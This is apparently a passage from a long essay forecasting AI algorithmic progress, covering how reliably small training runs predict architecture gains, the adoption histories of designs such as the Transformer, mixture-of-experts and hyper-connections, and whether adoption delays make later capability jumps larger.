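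### Predicting a large run from small ones

A lab can extrapolate from a series of smaller runs instead of assuming that a gain will stay the same at larger scale. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, OpenAI said it had predicted some aspects of the model's performance from runs that used at most a thousandth of the compute.

That impressive forecast was for a single design. A forecast accurate to within a few percent can still rank two designs in the wrong order if their performance is close. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale."

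Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three seeds each. For every pair of datasets, they checked whether the one that did better in a small model also did better at 1 billion parameters. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which it did.

Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the right dataset in about 80% of the 300 pairs, using about 2% as much compute as the larger runs. Guessing would be right half the time, so the small test is useful, but it would still get about 60 pairs wrong.

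Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of extrapolating from several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute than ranking the models at one size. Fitting a scaling law therefore can't be assumed to make small tests more reliable. However, ranking at one size works only if the order rarely changes as models grow, and that may be truer of datasets than of architectures.

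The size of the difference also matters. *Signal and Noise* (2025) starts from the hypothesis that rankings are more likely to change when scores are close or the benchmark is noisy. In support of this, Magnusson and colleagues found that decisions were better on benchmarks where the datasets' scores were widely spread and repeated runs agreed closely. The seven promising modifications that Zhao and colleagues retrained at a larger size fit the same pattern, since all of them stayed ahead of the baseline but their order changed. A tenfold gain would be much further from the baseline than any of them.

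### How errors grow with distance

Extrapolation multiplies small mistakes. Suppose a lab's small runs suggest that loss falls as compute to the power −0.05, but the exponent is wrong by 0.005. After five orders of magnitude, the predicted loss is off by a factor of 10^(0.005 × 5), or about 6%. Because loss falls so slowly, a 6% difference is worth a lot of compute:

error in compute = 10^(0.005 × 5 / 0.05) = 10^0.5 ≈ 3.2

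The table shows what this does to a predicted gain when one of the two exponents is wrong by that amount in either direction.

| Distance of the extrapolation | Error in compute | A predicted 10x gain could be | A predicted 1.2x gain could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1.6x | 6.3x to 16x | 0.8x to 1.9x |
| 1,000-fold | 2.0x | 5x to 20x | 0.6x to 2.4x |
| 100,000-fold | 3.2x | 3.2x to 32x | 0.4x to 3.8x |

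A predicted tenfold gain would still be clearly worth having after an error large enough to make a prediction of 1.2x useless. If both exponents are wrong by 0.005 and the errors are independent, the typical error after five orders of magnitude rises to about 5x, so the tenfold gain could be as low as 2x. The errors partly cancel if they have a common cause, such as unusual data. A lab can also shorten the extrapolation to a factor of 100 by running a test with 1% of a frontier run's compute.

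The comparison of Transformers and LSTMs shows the same effect with real data. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, all the advances they studied together give a gain of 3,360x over the LSTM. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by 25%, or about 0.0065, the estimate ranged from 485x to 35,860x. That range is far too wide for planning, but even the lowest value would justify switching from the LSTM.

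These calculations assume that the curve keeps its shape. The statistical error in the fitted exponents was at most 0.001, so Gundlach and colleagues expect most of the uncertainty to come from tuning, the choice of floor and the data. If the curve bends beyond the last test, the error could be much larger than any in the table, and the bend would not be visible in the small runs.

### When loss is a poor guide to ability

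Even with a perfect forecast of loss, a lab might not know which design is more useful. In the 2026 comparison by Zhao and colleagues, sigmoid attention had a slightly lower loss than SSMax, which adjusts the attention scores according to the length of the text. Their losses were 2.4% and 3.0% above the baseline's, respectively. But on the benchmarks, SSMax scored only 6 points below the baseline, while sigmoid attention scored 16 points below.

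Under the simple scaling law used above, a 2.4% higher loss is equivalent to wasting a little over a third of the compute. The 16-point fall is about four times the improvement expected from a tenfold gain.

Loss was a better guide to changes elsewhere in the network. The same study's version of Attention Residuals had a loss 13% higher than the baseline's, and Zhao and colleagues consider its 6-point drop consistent with that. They found the mismatch mainly in designs that change the output of the attention step. A new architecture is quite likely to replace attention, so it may be one of the designs for which loss is least reliable.

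Sigmoid attention's failure on benchmarks in the smaller run was a good predictor of its result in the larger one, where it was still 18 points below the baseline at 3 billion parameters. This is a reason to test designs on benchmarks as well as on loss, even at sizes where the scores are noisy.

Some benchmarks, however, are not useful for very small models. Magnusson and colleagues found that an easy set of science questions could predict which dataset would do better in the target runs, with five orders of magnitude less compute than those runs used. But on HellaSwag, which asks a model to choose the most sensible ending to a passage, results from models below a certain size gave almost no information. A breakthrough that mainly improved the abilities measured by such a test would look ordinary in models below that size.

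Part of the difficulty comes from counting only right and wrong answers. Suppose a better design raises the probability a model assigns to the correct answer from 10% to 20%, while the probability of a wrong answer stays at 40%. The model still chooses the wrong answer, so its score doesn't change. When Magnusson and colleagues used such probabilities in their small tests, they could predict the better dataset more than 80% of the time on several benchmarks, including HellaSwag and two programming tests, with 0.01% of the target compute.

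## How long past architectures took to be adopted

Successful designs have taken from about four months to 23 years to go from first publication to first use in a large model. Doubt about small tests was probably not the main cause of any of the long waits. More of them were due to missing data, chips or software, a lack of need, or faults that appeared only at larger scale.

The table lists the dates of publications and model releases, so the gaps are only a rough guide to the recognition delay. "Large" means large for its time, and the last row concerns a rule for allocating compute, not an architecture.

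| Design | First published | First large model | Gap | Most leading labs | Likely main cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional networks | 1989 | AlexNet, 2012 | 23 years | 2013–2014 | Too little data and computing power |
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT, June 2018 | 1 year | 2019 | Ordinary development time |
| Mixture-of-experts | January 2017 | GShard, June 2020 | 3.4 years | 2024–2025 | Difficult software, unstable training |
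| Multi-query attention | November 2019 | PaLM, April 2022 | 2.4 years | 2023–2024, through its successors | Little need for it at first |
| State-space models (Mamba) | December 2023 | Jamba, March 2024 | 4 months | Not yet, but several use hybrids | Poor recall without attention layers |
| Hyper-connections | September 2024 | DeepSeek-V4, June 2026 | 1.8 years | Several Chinese labs by August 2026 | Instability at scale, slow software |
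| Corrected compute allocation | March 2022 (error: January 2020) | Chinchilla, March 2022 | 2.2 years from the error | 2023 | Nobody suspected the error |

### Convolutional networks and the Transformer

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 10,000 parameters and learned from 7,291 images. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a convolutional network with 60 million parameters. They trained it on 1.2 million images in about six days, using two gaming graphics cards. In that year's ImageNet contest, AlexNet's five best guesses did not include the right label for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the next-best entry.

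Many vision researchers distrusted neural networks in the years before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but for most of that time nobody could have run a decisive test. Nvidia released its software for general computing on graphics cards in 2007, and the ImageNet dataset appeared in 2009, so the delay after both were available was three years. Within two years of AlexNet's win, nearly all the leading entries in the contest used convolutional networks.

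The Transformer faced far fewer obstacles to adoption. It ran efficiently on existing chips, its advantage was obvious in small tests, and Google released code for it the same month as the paper. OpenAI built its first GPT model on it a year later, and Google followed with BERT in October 2018. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* places the switch from LSTMs to Transformers in 2017 and 2018.

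Some products were slower to switch to the Transformer for reasons other than doubt about its results. In 2020, Google's translation service used a Transformer to read the original sentence and a recurrent network, an older design, to write the translation, because the recurrent network produced words faster.

The Transformer is the best guide to how labs would treat a future breakthrough because, unlike most of the other designs in the table, it clearly passes the tenfold threshold. But it's only one case, and a design that needed new software or new chips would have spread more slowly.

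### Mixture-of-experts was hard to run

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks and sends each token to only a few of them. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern version in January 2017 and tested it at large scale from the start, in LSTM-based models with up to 137 billion parameters. Google built a 600-billion-parameter Transformer this way in 2020, but most leading labs did not confirm that they used the design until 2024 and 2025.

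Much of the delay in adopting mixture-of-experts models came from engineering problems. The experts are on different chips, which have to exchange data at every mixture-of-experts layer, and some experts get too many tokens while others are idle. Training was also less stable. In its July 2024 report on Llama 3, Meta said it chose a standard design over mixture-of-experts for its 405-billion-parameter model to keep training stable. Nine months later it released Llama 4, which has mixture-of-experts layers.

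Meta's caution supports the general claim that labs avoid risks in their most expensive runs. It is poor evidence that unreliable small tests slow adoption, because Meta had plenty of compute and could read several years of published results from large models.

Secrecy makes the later dates uncertain. In 2023, unconfirmed reports described GPT-4 as a mixture-of-experts model. If they were right, OpenAI had adopted the design by August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. But outsiders could not inspect an OpenAI language model of this kind until the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. In that case, a date based on inspectable models would be three years too late.

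### Multi-query attention solved a problem few companies had

Unreliable small tests can't explain much of the delay between the 2019 paper on multi-query attention and the method's use in PaLM, because anyone could calculate how much memory it saves. Before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, few companies served large language models to many users, so most had little use for the saving.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* notes that the method also made models somewhat worse at a given text length, and that later versions recovered most of the loss. Two such versions are grouped-query attention, from 2023, and latent attention, from 2024. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads shares its own set of stored information, instead of all the heads sharing one set.

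The grouped version was closely related to the original but spread in months instead of years. By then companies needed the saving. Google researchers published the method in May 2023 and showed that a lab could convert an existing model with about 5% of the compute used to train it, so a lab could try the method without risking a frontier training run. Meta released Llama 2, whose largest model used the method, that July, so it must have chosen the method at about the time the paper appeared, or earlier.

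### State-space models and a lab that changed its mind

The Mamba paper tested models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Less than four months after it came out, AI21 Labs released Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter model that combined Mamba and attention layers. So at least one company was willing to scale up a new design almost 20-fold based on small tests.

In June 2024, researchers at Nvidia tested Mamba at a larger scale, comparing it with the Transformer in models of 8 billion parameters trained on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba models did well on many tasks but were worse than Transformers at copying information from their input. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the ordinary Transformer by an average of 2.65 points on 12 tasks.

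The hybrids of 2026 often use methods related to Mamba. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a model with 125 billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba. Three of every four layers use one such method, Gated DeltaNet, and the fourth uses attention. For each new token, a Gated DeltaNet layer looks up what its fixed-size memory already holds for similar content and stores only how the new content differs, while letting old content fade.

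The Qwen Team tested this mixture in models of 25 billion parameters, training each on 480 billion tokens. The hybrid averaged 53.8% on nine benchmarks, compared with 49.9% for a model with full attention throughout.

MiniMax moved in the opposite direction, from a hybrid back to full attention. In January 2025 it released a 456-billion-parameter model in which seven of every eight layers used linear attention, another method with a fixed-size memory. Its next main model, M2, released in October 2025, used full attention in every layer. The company said its hybrids had matched full attention on standard benchmarks but had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning at larger scale. It also said the software for linear attention was less mature.

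This was a false positive that MiniMax didn't catch before releasing a model with the design. The benchmarks in its earlier tests didn't measure the ability that the design harmed, so more runs with the same benchmarks wouldn't have revealed the problem. Qwen's later success with a different hybrid suggests that the fault lay in MiniMax's version or its training, not in hybrids in general.

The Qwen Team found that removing the signals that tell attention layers the order of the words made little difference during the main training, but after the final stages the model much more often failed to stop writing. The team also found that letting each layer read only two of the network's four running totals barely raised the loss at first, but did harm as training continued. Both changes would have passed a test ladder made up of short training runs.

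### Hyper-connections, from 7 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion

Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replaced the ordinary Transformer's single running total of layer outputs with several parallel totals, called streams, usually four. With X for the streams, a layer does this:

new X = M × X + w × F(r × X)

Here r is a list of weights for combining the streams into one input, F is the layer's usual computation, w sets how much of the output goes to each stream, and the matrix M mixes the streams. The network learns r, w and M.

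Zhu and colleagues at ByteDance tested the design in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. One mixture-of-experts model learned 1.8 times as fast as its baseline, and none of the 1-billion-parameter runs that used the design had a sudden jump in loss. The tests were not tiny, since training a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that when DeepSeek trained a 27-billion-parameter model, the loss jumped at around step 12,000. The mixing matrices were amplifying the signal by a factor of up to 3,000 as it passed through the network. Small amplifications compound with depth, so 10% per layer becomes about 45-fold after 40 layers and 3,000-fold after 84. A shallower network can therefore look stable.

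The constrained version, mHC, forces the entries of M to be positive or zero, with every row and column adding up to one. Mixing then produces weighted averages, which can't blow up the signal. The largest measured amplification fell to about 1.6. On eight benchmarks, the ordinary network averaged 53.1%, the original hyper-connections 56.7% and mHC 57.6%. The original hyper-connections beat the ordinary network despite being unstable, so the small tests had correctly shown their benefit but failed to reveal their instability.

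The other obstacle was software. Hyper-connections add very little arithmetic, but with four streams, a simple implementation moves about 11 times as much data in and out of memory for this part of the network. DeepSeek wrote special code that kept the extra training time to 6.7%. *On the Design of Hyper-Connections* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) measured between 7% and 27% with its own efficient version. A design that saves a sixth of the arithmetic, a gain of 1.2x, saves no training time if each step takes 20% longer, so whether a lab should adopt it can depend on how good the code is.

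| Date | Model | Version | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | ByteDance tests | Original | Up to 7 billion |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek tests | Constrained (mHC) | Up to 27 billion |
| June 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Constrained (mHC) | 1.6 trillion |
| August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Gated Residual | 125 billion |
| August 2026 | Hy4 preview | Identity | 770 billion |

Accounts of who uses hyper-connections conflict partly because the name covers several designs. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) confirms that both V4 models use the constrained version. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes an identity version with four streams, which leaves out the mixing step. Channel Insider's *Tencent Hy4 Challenges Chinese AI Rivals With 770B Parameters* (2026) dates Hy4 Preview's release to 28 August.

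*GHC* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Qwen as another user of the identity version. Qwen's model does leave out the mixing, but it reads the streams differently, with a separate weight for every number in each stream. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) describes a model that reads its four streams the same way.

Tencent and Qwen both dropped mixing, the part that had looked most valuable in DeepSeek's early tests. Mixing accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 total reduction in loss in those tests, but DeepSeek had added it before the learned reading and writing weights. Zhang and colleagues found that either part alone gives results comparable to mHC, so whichever one a lab adds first appears to produce most of the improvement. In their 15-billion-parameter models, the loss was 1.659 with constrained mixing, 1.660 without any mixing, and 1.678 for the ordinary network.

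DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, so its training took about 10^25 FLOP. That is more than 400 times the compute of the largest ByteDance test, but about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. So no published use of hyper-connections has been a frontier-scale training run. American labs may use them without saying so, and ByteDance may have used them in its own products before DeepSeek did.

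The public delay lasted 21 months because DeepSeek had to fix a real fault, write new code, and then train and release a very large model. The figure could change a good deal if either company had an unpublished head start. Doubting the 7-billion-parameter results would have been reasonable, since if a lab had trusted them and gone straight to a frontier run, that run might have failed.

Labs can now look for such faults with less compute. The Qwen Team imitates the instability of large runs in medium-sized models by raising the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, to four times its best value. At that rate, its previous architecture had frequent jumps in loss and the new one had none. The full-size run also went smoothly. If such stress tests prove reliable, they should help labs adopt designs whose main weakness is instability sooner.

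### The compute-allocation error of 2020

With C for compute, OpenAI's rule of January 2020 and DeepMind's correction of March 2022 divided training compute between model size and data roughly as follows:

- 2020: size grows as C^0.73, and data as C^0.27
- 2022: size and data both grow as C^0.5

With ten times the compute, the first rule makes the model 5.4 times as large and gives it 1.9 times as much data. The second multiplies both model size and data by 3.2.

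Part of the error arose because the OpenAI researchers didn't count a model's embedding parameters, a table that turns each token into a list of numbers. This omission distorts small runs most, because the table is a larger share of a small model. A model with six layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens has 26 million parameters in the table and only 19 million elsewhere. In GPT-3, the table is less than half a percent of the total. Between those two models, the total number of parameters grows about 3,900-fold, but the number without the table grows 9,200-fold. Leaving out the table therefore makes the ideal size seem to grow faster with compute than it does.

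The fixed warm-up had a similar effect. During warm-up, the adjustments to the model start small and gradually get larger. With little compute, a relatively large model gets few training steps, and a long warm-up wastes many of them. This made smaller models look better than they were at the low end of the compute range, so the best model size appeared to rise more steeply with compute.

The ratio of tokens to parameters shows how labs responded.

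| Model | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LLaMA | February 2023 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 22 |

DeepMind trained the smaller Chinchilla model with the same compute as Gopher, and it did better on most tests. Google had largely finished PaLM by then. Meta's LLaMA followed the new ratio of training data to model size 11 months after the correction. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made training 3.7x more efficient at 2023 compute levels, although they warn that nobody knows which scaling rule many of the models followed.

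The compute needed to find the error doesn't fully explain why it lasted. The search that exposed it took more than 400 training runs, but one of DeepMind's main experiments compared models at nine compute budgets, the largest of which, 3 × 10^21 FLOP, was less than 1% of Gopher's. OpenAI or Google could have run that experiment in 2020. They probably didn't because they had a published formula that seemed to work and no particular reason to check it.

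In this case labs trusted small runs too readily, whereas under the gradual view they would doubt such results. Better-designed small runs then supplied most of the evidence for the correction, and one large, convincing demonstration helped change the field's practice quickly.

### Two candidates in late 2026

Li and colleagues propose an extension of hyper-connections that splits each layer into groups and lets each group read its own combination of the four streams, whereas in the identity version every part of a layer reads the same combination. They tested the extension in models of up to 13 billion parameters and report that it makes training 35% more efficient than an ordinary Transformer's and 10% more efficient than the identity version's.

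The table compares the loss of the three designs.

| Model | Ordinary | Identity version | Grouped version | Grouped minus ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 430 million, no experts | 2.071 | 2.035 | 2.016 | −0.055 |
| 4 billion, with experts | 1.926 | 1.907 | 1.886 | −0.040 |
| 13 billion, with experts | 1.705 | 1.690 | 1.678 | −0.028 |

The improvement in loss halves between the smallest and largest models. That doesn't prove that the compute-equivalent gain is shrinking, because the same fall in loss takes more compute in a better model, and the models differ in more than size. But a lab would want to know whether the trend continues before using the design in a model with several hundred billion parameters.

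The method's stability also needs to be tested at a larger scale. In the 430-million-parameter model, an earlier form of the method produced gradients, the signals that adjust the parameters, more than 30 times as large as normal. Changing the scale in the formula fixed this. Training a deeper network on trillions of tokens would show whether the fix holds, and its later stages could reveal faults like the ones Qwen found. Several of the researchers work at StepFun, a Chinese company that trains large models, so the design could plausibly get such a test. *xHC* (2026), a rival extension with 16 streams, has been tested at up to 18 billion parameters and gained an average of 4 points over the constrained version.

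BDH-CQ is a much more radical candidate. Its developer, Pathway, wants to replace the Transformer with a design that reasons without putting its intermediate steps into words. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that the company tested BDH-CQ on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. Pathway's researchers say the model costs up to 11 times less to run than a leading OpenAI model. *What Comes After Transformers?* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Pathway's chief executive, gives the model's size as 150 million parameters.

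The figure of 11 applies to running the finished model and isn't a compute-equivalent gain in training. A model that only has to solve puzzles also needs far less knowledge than a general-purpose one, so some of the saving may come from the narrower task. A more informative test would compare the architecture with a well-tuned Transformer on ordinary text and code, using the same data and compute, at several sizes up to billions of parameters. At the prices used earlier, a run of 10^21 FLOP costs a few thousand dollars, so even a small company could afford the first runs.

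### Designs that nobody adopted

Like the list of past breakthroughs, the table of adoption dates leaves out good designs that nobody adopted, so it probably understates how long good designs take to be adopted. Suppose there were eight good designs. Labs adopted four of them after one, two, three and seven years, and still haven't adopted the other four after ten. The median time to adoption is two and a half years for the adopted designs, but at least eight and a half for all eight. Statisticians can correct for designs that haven't yet been adopted when they know how many there are, but nobody knows how many good architectures researchers have dropped.

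Some of the benefit of hyper-connections was available a year before the paper that made them well known. In 2023 researchers at Google published Alternating Updates, which also widened the running total into several parallel streams. The Qwen Team later returned to this neglected idea and tried a simplified version in a model of 25 billion parameters. Each layer read a weighted sum of four streams and wrote its output to one of them in turn. This lowered the loss by about 0.01 with almost no extra arithmetic, while the team's full design lowered it by 0.027 in a somewhat longer run.

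Hindsight can also make delays look too long. A successful design usually has earlier precursors that could be counted as its origin. Researchers described networks of specialised experts in 1991, and measuring from that date would add 26 years to the gap for mixture-of-experts. People also tend to write about ideas that waited decades for adoption, and rarely about the many improvements that labs adopted within weeks.

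A lab could estimate how often it wrongly rejects ideas by retesting a random sample of its rejections. Retesting a hundred ideas at 10^21 FLOP each would cost roughly $140,000 to $280,000. If five turned out to be good, that would suggest about one in twenty rejections was a mistake. The retests would still miss any design that overtakes existing ones only in larger runs.

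## Whether a delay makes the eventual jump smaller or larger

A delay spreads a breakthrough's effects over time, as the gradual view requires, only if labs use the design while they are still deciding whether to adopt it fully. Suppose a design offers a tenfold gain and labs take three years to adopt it fully. The gain arrives in stages if they use the design in a small model in the first year, in part of a larger one in the second and in a frontier run in the third, but all at once if they ignore it for three years and then switch.

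An unused design can also become more valuable, because frontier runs keep growing in the meantime.

### How waiting changes the gain

Let C0 be the compute of a frontier run today and G0 the design's gain at that size. If the gain grows with compute as a power law, then at compute C it is:

G = G0 × (C / C0)^a

The exponent a has the same meaning as k in the earlier crossover example. If frontier compute grows g-fold a year, then after a delay of d years C is g^d times C0, so:

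G = G0 × g^(a × d)

If an architecture's gain is proportional to compute raised to the power a, then with a = 0.2 and compute growing fourfold a year, a three-year delay multiplies the gain by 4^0.6, or about 2.3, so a tenfold gain becomes 23-fold. If a is zero, the delay doesn't change the gain. If a is negative, as it would be for a design that helps small models most, the delay shrinks the gain.

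The best evidence for realistic values of a comes from the scaling curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted. Loss fell with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.089 for a Transformer built in the early style, which makes a about 0.33. The earlier figure of 0.39 was for a modern Transformer with several later refinements, so 0.33 better measures the effect of the change in architecture alone. For the refinements alone, a is only about 0.045.

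Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. The table shows how much a delay would multiply the gain at that rate.

| Type of design | a | 1 year | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain at every scale | 0 | 1x | 1x | 1x |
| Like the later refinements to the Transformer | 0.045 | 1.1x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| Intermediate | 0.2 | 1.4x | 2.6x | 5x |
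| Like the switch from LSTM to Transformer | 0.33 | 1.7x | 4.9x | 14x |

The last row depends on curves fitted to tiny models. The three-year figure would be 3.3x if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller, and 7.2x if it were 25% larger. The corrected compute-allocation rule of 2022 had a similar exponent, about 0.4 for runs between 10^21 and 10^23 FLOP. But these are only two cases, and both are among the largest advances on record.

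Forethought suggests that an algorithm worth 3x today might be worth 100x if its discovery were delayed. If a is 0.33, that increase would take about six and a half years. But growing compute would also make the algorithm easier to notice, so a long delay is unlikely when a is large, unless something other than scale hides the algorithm's advantage.

A lab that adopted a Transformer-like breakthrough immediately would start with a tenfold gain, which would then grow 1.7x a year and reach 49x after three years. A lab that waited three years would get the whole 49x in one step. For this kind of design, delay therefore makes the jump larger, which is the opposite of what the gradual view requires.

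### How many years of progress a gain is worth

A tenfold gain is less dramatic in a field that improves several-fold every year anyway. Researchers multiply a model's training compute by the efficiency of its software, meaning its algorithms and data, to get its effective compute. If compute grows g-fold a year and software efficiency grows s-fold, a gain of G is worth this many years of ordinary progress:

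years = log(G) / log(g × s)

When compute grows fourfold a year and software improves threefold, effective compute grows 12-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals 0.9 years of growth and a hundredfold gain equals 1.9 years.

The software figure is very uncertain. In February 2026, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. An earlier study that Ho led estimated 3x. Ho finds the higher figure hard to explain by algorithms alone, because it would mean that DeepSeek-V3 was about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, a fairly similar model almost six years older. Ho suspects better data accounts for much of the difference.

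Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a much slower rate. They took one published training recipe and one public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained models with different combinations of them, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Recipes and data together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, recipes alone by 1.24x, and data alone by 1.51x. Their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, so they would have missed gains that appear only at larger scale, and they didn't study reinforcement learning. The estimate of less than 10x since 2018 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* is equivalent to about 1.3x a year, not counting better data.

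High estimates may also include the growing advantage of old discoveries. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage of mixture-of-experts Transformers over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year.

The table converts two gains into years for each of these rates. The last two columns show the results if growth in training compute slowed to 2.5x a year. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of newly sold AI chips is growing at that rate.

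| Software progress a year | 10x gain, compute growing 5x | 100x gain, compute growing 5x | 10x gain, compute growing 2.5x | 100x gain, compute growing 2.5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 0.7 years | 1.4 years |
| 3x | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 1.57x | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |
| 1.3x | 1.2 years | 2.5 years | 2.0 years | 3.9 years |

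Growth in training compute could plausibly slow. Labs have been lengthening their training runs by about 1.4x a year, but Epoch AI expects this to stop being worthwhile at around nine months, a length that frontier runs may reach by about 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6x a year instead of fivefold. Epoch AI also estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a model and releasing it, because companies have to build data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories.

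Algorithmic progress might slow at the same time. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models it as a by-product of investment in compute, so in that model it slows when the investment does. A breakthrough would then stand out more, because the trend around it would be flatter.

Recent evidence suggests that progress has sped up instead. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic for 11 weeks in 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier pace, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. The estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4x when METR included other companies' models. If the whole field sped up twofold,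 each breakthrough would equal half as many years of progress.

### The delay and the jump together

The next table combines the two calculations for a design with a = 0.33 and a tenfold gain when it first works. Compute grows fivefold a year throughout.

| Delay | Gain when adopted | Worth, if software improves 3x a year | Worth, if software improves 1.57x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10x | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |
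| 1 year | 17x | 1.0 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years | 49x | 1.4 years | 1.9 years |
| 5 years | 142x | 1.8 years | 2.4 years |

Each year of waiting adds two or three months' worth of progress to the jump. A three-year delay multiplies the gain almost fivefold, but the jump grows only from about 10 months' worth of progress to 17. So even for a Transformer-like design, the original gain accounts for more of the jump than the delay does.

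A breakthrough worth 10 to 17 months of progress would be a far larger break from the trend than Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on dozens of benchmarks into one score. *Over eight months of progress in two* estimates from a graph that Mythos Preview scored about 8 points more on Anthropic's version of the index than the company's best model of two months earlier. At the previous rate of about 16 points a year, that gain would have taken six months, so the release was about four months ahead of the trend.

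### What could soften the jump

Labs wouldn't stand still during the delay. They would keep improving the old design, and some of those improvements might not work with the new one. If such improvements make the old design h times as efficient each year, a delay multiplies the new design's gain by:

(g^a / h)^d

Suppose h is 1.24, the yearly improvement that Patel and Han measured for model recipes, and none of it carries over to the new architecture. A tenfold gain that is the same at every scale would shrink to about 5x after three years. A gain that grows like the Transformer's would still increase, but to 26x instead of 49x. Whenever a is below about 0.13, a delay by itself makes the jump smaller, which is the best case for the gradual view.

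In practice, many improvements would carry over, including most of those in data, but gains often overlap, as they did in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

Gradual adoption would more reliably make the jump smaller. If labs got a 49x gain in three equal yearly steps, each step would be a 3.7x gain. At the 3x software rate, that adds about half a year of progress to each of the three years. Hybrids could spread out the gain like this if part of the new design works inside a Transformer.

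Small products give a weaker early warning. Suppose a company first uses the design in a cheap model trained with a thousandth of a frontier run's compute. If a is 0.33, the gain at that size is about a tenth as large, so a design worth 49x at the frontier would seem worth 5x. People outside the company would learn that the design works, but they could easily underestimate its gain at the frontier.

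The first full-size model would probably also have imperfect training settings. If those settings wasted half its compute, later versions could recover the loss. But a factor of two equals only about three months of progress at the 3x rate, so retuning would spread only a small part of the jump over later versions.

Reasoning models show how a large gain can reach users over several releases. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the gain from reasoning was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 in September 2024, o1 scored 143 that December and o3 scored 147 in April 2025. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. At that rate, the ten-point rise from o1-mini to o3 would have taken about 21 months instead of seven. Some of the rise came from other improvements, and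 the starting point, o1-mini, was a small model.

Labs could introduce reasoning this way because they could apply it to existing models and then increase the compute they used for it. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the recent rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute spending. A new architecture usually requires training a model from scratch, so its first full-size version would probably deliver more of the gain at once.

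### What could sharpen it

If a design suits current chips, a lab could run it in its existing data centres, whereas building a new one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years, according to Epoch AI.

The lab might also give the breakthrough an unusually large training run by taking chips from other experiments or from serving customers. Quadrupling the run would multiply effective compute by 4 × 4^0.33, or 6.3, because a Transformer-like design also becomes more efficient as it grows. That increase is worth about eight months of progress at the 3x software rate, slightly more than the seven months that a three-year delay adds. But the lab would have used up most of a year's normal growth in training compute, so its next model might improve less than usual.

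Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that a lot of AI compute is outside the top labs. A lab with enough money might also rent some of it, and other companies could use it to copy the design. This supply may not last, because the top labs could control a much larger share within a few years.

The jump would be more likely to come on time if several labs switched to the new architecture together. If each lab's first full-size attempt had an independent 50% chance of working, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of four labs would succeed. Competition would push labs to switch at about the same time, because one that held back a working breakthrough could quickly fall behind. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, the lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has passed from one lab to another 12 times since March 2023.

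### Gradual inside the lab, sudden outside it

A lab can hide a gradual rise from everyone else by not releasing its intermediate models.

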